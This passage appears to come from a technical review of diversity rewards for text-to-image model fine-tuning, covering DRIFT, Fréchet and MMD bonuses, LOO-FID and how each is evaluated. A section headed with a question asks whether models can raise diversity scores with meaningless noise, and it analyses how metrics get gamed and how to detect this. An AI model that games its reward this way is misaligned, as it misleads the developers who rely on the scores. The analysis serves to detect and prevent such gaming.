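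In tests of DRIFT's separate parts, prompt noise alone raised DreamSim diversity by 9% and CLIP diversity by 15%, and image selection alone raised them by 24% and 29%. The bonus alone raised DreamSim diversity more than CLIP diversity, by 50% compared with 29%, which suggests that it inflated the DreamSim score somewhat. With all three parts, however, the two measures rose by similar amounts, 84% and 87%. CLIP is also not a fully independent check, because DreamSim includes CLIP encoders.

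Small differences between these methods can depend on the prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPS v2 as the reward, GARDO's and DiverseGRPO's Vendi scores were 6% to 7% lower than plain GRPO's on 40 prompts but 5% to 6% higher on 200. The comparison comes from DRIFT's developers, so it is stronger evidence that diversity bonuses help than it is that DRIFT is the best of them.

### FID as a reward

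FID is an unsigned distance, but the bonus derived from it can distinguish too little variety from too much. For a single feature with value f, the bonus is

−2(μ − μ_ref) f − (1 − σ_ref/σ)(f − μ)²,

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the model's images, and μ_ref and σ_ref are those of the reference. If the model's spread is half the reference's and the means agree, the bonus is (f − μ)², which favours images far from the average. If the spread is 1.5 times too large, the bonus is −(f − μ)²/3, which favours images near the average. If only the mean is too high, the bonus favours lower values of f.

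Like FID, this reward can fail to detect lost diversity. In the earlier example, the two remaining pictures have the same mean and spread as the base model's pictures, so every image gets a bonus of zero and the reward does nothing to bring back the missing pictures.

Passaro and colleagues use the base model as the reference for their Fréchet bonus, but other researchers use real images. Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026) apply a method called LOO-FID to generators that build an image piece by piece. It scores each image by how much the distance to real images changes when that image is left out. Passaro and colleagues show that this score is approximately the same as their bonus, up to a constant and a scale factor. To simplify the calculation, LOO-FID uses each feature's variance and ignores how features vary together. It would therefore not penalize the earlier model whose dogs lay down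 almost only indoors, as long as each feature kept its usual mean and spread.

*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the FID between a large generated set and real data as the reward. A lower FID after this training is weak evidence of better or more varied images, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID by about two thirds just by choosing which faces to sample. If the Fréchet distance also fell substantially with CLIP or DINOv2 features, the gain would be less likely to depend on quirks of Inception's features.

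### Can meaningless variation raise the scores?

Different noise in each image can raise a pairwise score, so Liu and colleagues cap DRIFT's bonus. They found training more stable with a moderate cap than with a high or low one, but they did not measure whether a model trained without the cap would learn to produce noise.

The MMD bonus reduces the incentive to add noise but doesn't fully remove it. Suppose a collapsed model's images are 0.5 apart and each is 1 away from the base model's images, and that adding noise to one image increases all its squared distances by 0.5. Its squared distance from the other images in its group rises from 0.25 to 0.75. With the exponent of 1.75, the first term of the MMD bonus rises by 0.48, but the second term, which is subtracted, rises by 0.43, so the noise increases the bonus by only 0.05.

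How easily a model can game a metric also depends on the training method. In the policy-gradient approach of Passaro and colleagues, the bonus is just a weight on each finished image, and no gradient passes through the encoder. The model can therefore learn a trick only if some of its own images already contain it. Backpropagating through a metric would be riskier because the gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score. The clearest example of a set metric being gamed, Chen's noise-like images with a good FID, came from this kind of direct optimisation.

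There is little sign of such gaming in the models trained with diversity bonuses. Adding noise to raise diversity should move images away from the base model's, but the pairwise bonus of Passaro and colleagues raised diversity without raising drift on the task prompts. The closest result to a warning sign was on DrawBench after training on text rendering, where the model with the pairwise bonus became slightly more diverse than the base model (0.281 compared with 0.274), but its ImageReward was 0.837, compared with 0.886 for RAM without the bonus. PickScore was also slightly lower. These differences are larger than the variation between runs, but the fall in ImageReward is tiny in practical terms, since it means that about 51% of people would prefer the image from RAM alone.

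Different checks detect different kinds of gaming. A second encoder can reveal a trick that works only on the encoder used in training, but strong noise would probably raise distances in both. Drift and per-image quality scores are better at detecting noise, but they can miss variation that people may not value, such as random changes to the background, when every picture still looks good. A metric also loses some independence if developers use it to choose λ or the final checkpoint, even if it is never part of the reward.

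Human raters could judge whether the extra variety is worth having by comparing whole sets of images, but the experiments with GARDO, DRIFT and the bonuses of Passaro and colleagues did not include any raters. The models matched at a GenEval score of 0.96 would suit such a test well. Raters could compare eight images from RAM with eight from RAM plus a bonus, and say which set varies more in a named attribute and which they prefer.
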